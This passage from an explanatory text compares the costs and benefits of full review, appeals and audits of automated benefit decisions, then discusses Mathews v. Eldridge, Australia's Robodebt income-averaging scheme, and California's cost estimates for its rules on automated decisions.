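| Every file | 4,000,000 | 3,200 | 1,200,000 | 5,200,000 |
| Appeals only | 40,000 | 160 | 5,760,000 | 5,800,000 |
| Audit of 2,000 files | 80,000 | 2,000 | 3,000,000 | 3,080,000 |

The audit has the lowest total by far. The auditors would catch about 64 of the roughly 80 errors in the sample. Around 32 of those caught would involve seasonal work, enough to make the pattern obvious. The table leaves out the cost of changing the software and the other 32 or so errors that the agency would also correct.

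Reviewing every file corrects the most errors, but it is only just worth the money. Checking a file is worthwhile if

e × c × h > k

where e is the chance that the decision is wrong, c the chance that the reviewer notices, h the harm from an error and k the cost of the check. Here the left side is 0.04 × 0.8 × 1,500 = 48 euros, and the check costs 40. If reviewers caught only three in five errors, the benefit would fall to 36 euros and the agency would lose money. That is quite possible, because people who check software that is usually right tend to make less effort, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment apparently did. The agency could instead review only those files where a mistake would cost more than 1,250 euros, the point at which a check pays for itself.

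The audit's advantage comes almost entirely from the shared cause. If every error had a different cause, the audit would correct only the 64 it caught, preventing 96,000 euros of harm at a cost of 80,000 euros. The result would be the same if the auditors reported the rule about seasonal work and nobody changed it. If the agency corrects the rule, its error rate falls to 2% and checking a file is then worth only 24 euros, so it makes sense to audit before deciding whether to review every file.

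Reviewers' time is best spent on appeals, since one in five appellants has been wronged and checking an appeal is worth 240 euros on average. But few people appeal. If clearer explanations raised the share of wronged people who appeal from 5% to 15%, and unfounded appeals rose in proportion, the agency would prevent another 480,000 euros of harm and spend 80,000 more on reviews. The difference of 400,000 euros would pay for 100,000 explanation letters at 4 euros each. If the letters led hardly any more people to appeal, the agency could not justify them by the harm they prevented, though people might still want to know why they had been refused.

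None of these totals includes the cost of waiting. At an hour per file, reviewing every file would take about 60 full-time employees, and people might wait weeks for decisions that the software makes in seconds. If the delay cost each person 8 euros, it would cancel out the 800,000-euro advantage of full review over no review. An audit of past decisions delays nobody, and appeals delay only the people who make them. The agency could also pay people first and check afterwards, but it would have to recover money from some of them.

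### Mathews v. Eldridge

American courts weigh similar considerations when they decide what procedure the government owes someone before taking away a benefit. In 1972 a state agency told George Eldridge, who was receiving federal disability benefits, that it no longer considered him disabled. He disputed this in writing, but the Social Security Administration stopped his payments. He could have a hearing afterwards, but argued that due process entitled him to one beforehand. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled against him after weighing:

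- the private interest at stake;
- the risk of error under the existing procedure, and how much an additional safeguard would probably reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the money and work that the safeguard would require.

The Court reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, do not depend on financial need, so people could usually bear the wait. It also considered written medical reports fairly reliable and thought a hearing before every termination would be expensive. The three factors correspond roughly to h, to e and c, and to k in the agency's calculation, though courts don't usually put numbers on them.

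The parties would often dispute the numbers anyway. In Eldridge's case, they proposed reversal rates ranging from 3.3% overall to 58.6% among appealed decisions. Neither is the true error rate, because many people who wrongly lose a benefit never appeal. Similarly, in the invented agency, 20% of appellants have been wronged but only 4% of all decisions are mistaken.

The test also relies on what usually happens. According to the dissent, Eldridge's family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and all had to sleep in one bed. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976 that the Court had left out dignity and equality. A person may want to hear the reasons and reply to them even if the answer will not change, and the test gives little weight to this.

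The test concerns the procedure each person should receive, so it is also a poor guide to whether an agency should audit its system for everyone's benefit. It doesn't apply to private lenders or employers, because the constitutional guarantee of due process binds only the government.

### Robodebt

The Australian welfare-debt scheme that became known as Robodebt began in 2015. The government promised that it would save 2 billion Australian dollars, according to The Conversation. The software divided each person's annual income from tax office records by 26 and compared the result with the income they had reported for each fortnight.

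Suppose a woman earned 2,000 dollars in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13, when she claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. The software spread her annual total of 26,000 dollars evenly, assigning her 1,000 dollars in every fortnight. To simplify the real rules, suppose the benefit was 500 dollars a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar she earned above 100. She was entitled to the full 500 when she had no work, so she owed nothing. But an income of 1,000 would have entitled her to only 50, so the scheme would demand 450 dollars for each of the 13 fortnights she claimed, or 5,850 dollars in all.

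The Robodebt scheme saved agency staff time largely by making people disprove the debts it claimed they owed. If they couldn't supply payslips or bank statements, the agency could rely on an average of their income. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, the scheme covered payments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, so some people had to look for records from employers they had left years before.

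Successful appeals helped individuals but left the scheme's formula in place. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that a tribunal rejected income averaging in numerous cases while the scheme continued. The tribunal had already exposed the error that an audit comparing a few dozen debts with payslips would have found, but nobody had both the power and the will to make the agency stop.

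In November 2019 the government announced that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaging. It later admitted that the calculations had no proper legal basis. By then it had claimed money from about 433,000 people and wrongfully recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 of them, as The New Daily (2023) reported.

The government had to repay that money. It also agreed to pay 112 million dollars in a class action settlement in 2020 and a further 475 million in 2025, a total of 587 million. That total excludes the cost of running the scheme and of the royal commission that investigated it, which had a budget of about 30 million. The report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme has a chapter on the economic costs, including the "unreality of its projected savings".

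The commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the commission's verdict that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

A more interpretable model would not have prevented any of this, because dividing by 26 is already easy to understand. The agency needed to check the result against real payslips before demanding money, but its expected savings depended on skipping that check.

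### What explanation rules cost businesses

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Final Statement of Reasons* estimates that the state's new rules on automated decisions will cost 5,233 businesses about 448 million US dollars over ten years. That is roughly 86,000 dollars per business, or 8,600 a year.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment Summary* (2024) gave a much higher earlier estimate of 835 million dollars in the first year and 125 to 250 million in each later year. The estimate fell largely because the regulator narrowed the rules to important decisions in which a system replaces or substantially replaces human judgement. Businesses will save money partly because fewer people will have a right to an explanation.

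The regulator used its own "knowledge and expertise" to estimate how many businesses the rules cover, so the true cost could be quite different. It also expects 282 billion dollars in benefits from the whole package of regulations, which includes cybersecurity audits and risk assessments, but all of those benefits come from preventing cybercrime. It put no monetary value on correcting wrong decisions or understanding correct ones, so its figures cannot be used to judge whether the rules on automated decisions are worth their cost.

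Business groups thought even the 2024 estimate was too low. *Proposed Privacy Regulations Will Hurt Business, Consumers* (2024), by CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, cites a report's criticisms that the regulator underestimated what auditors and employees earn, left out businesses based in other states, and ignored lost productivity. These criticisms are reasonable, since costs to out-of-state businesses still count. After the regulator adopted the final rules, CalChamber (2025) complained that tens of thousands of Californians would lose their jobs. The regulator expects the package to eliminate 92,000 jobs in the first year, though it predicts 358,000 new ones by the tenth. However, the rules on automated decisions account for only 9% of the package's direct costs, and cybersecurity audits for 71%.

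The California Association of Realtors told the California Privacy Protection Agency that customers would pay, and that first-time home buyers would suffer most. Businesses will probably pass on some of the cost. But without review, the people a system wrongly refuses bear the cost of its mistakes, and they may be less able to afford it than customers as a group. A lender that pays 40 euros to check a file gains little from preventing 1,500 euros of harm to somebody else, so it will tend to check too few files unless the law requires more. If the law also binds its competitors, the lender need not fear losing business to one that skips the checks.

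Small deployers have a stronger complaint, because much of the work is the same however many people they assess. A business that spends $8,600 a year would spend 86 cents per person if it made decisions about 10,000 people, but $86 per person if it made decisions about 100.
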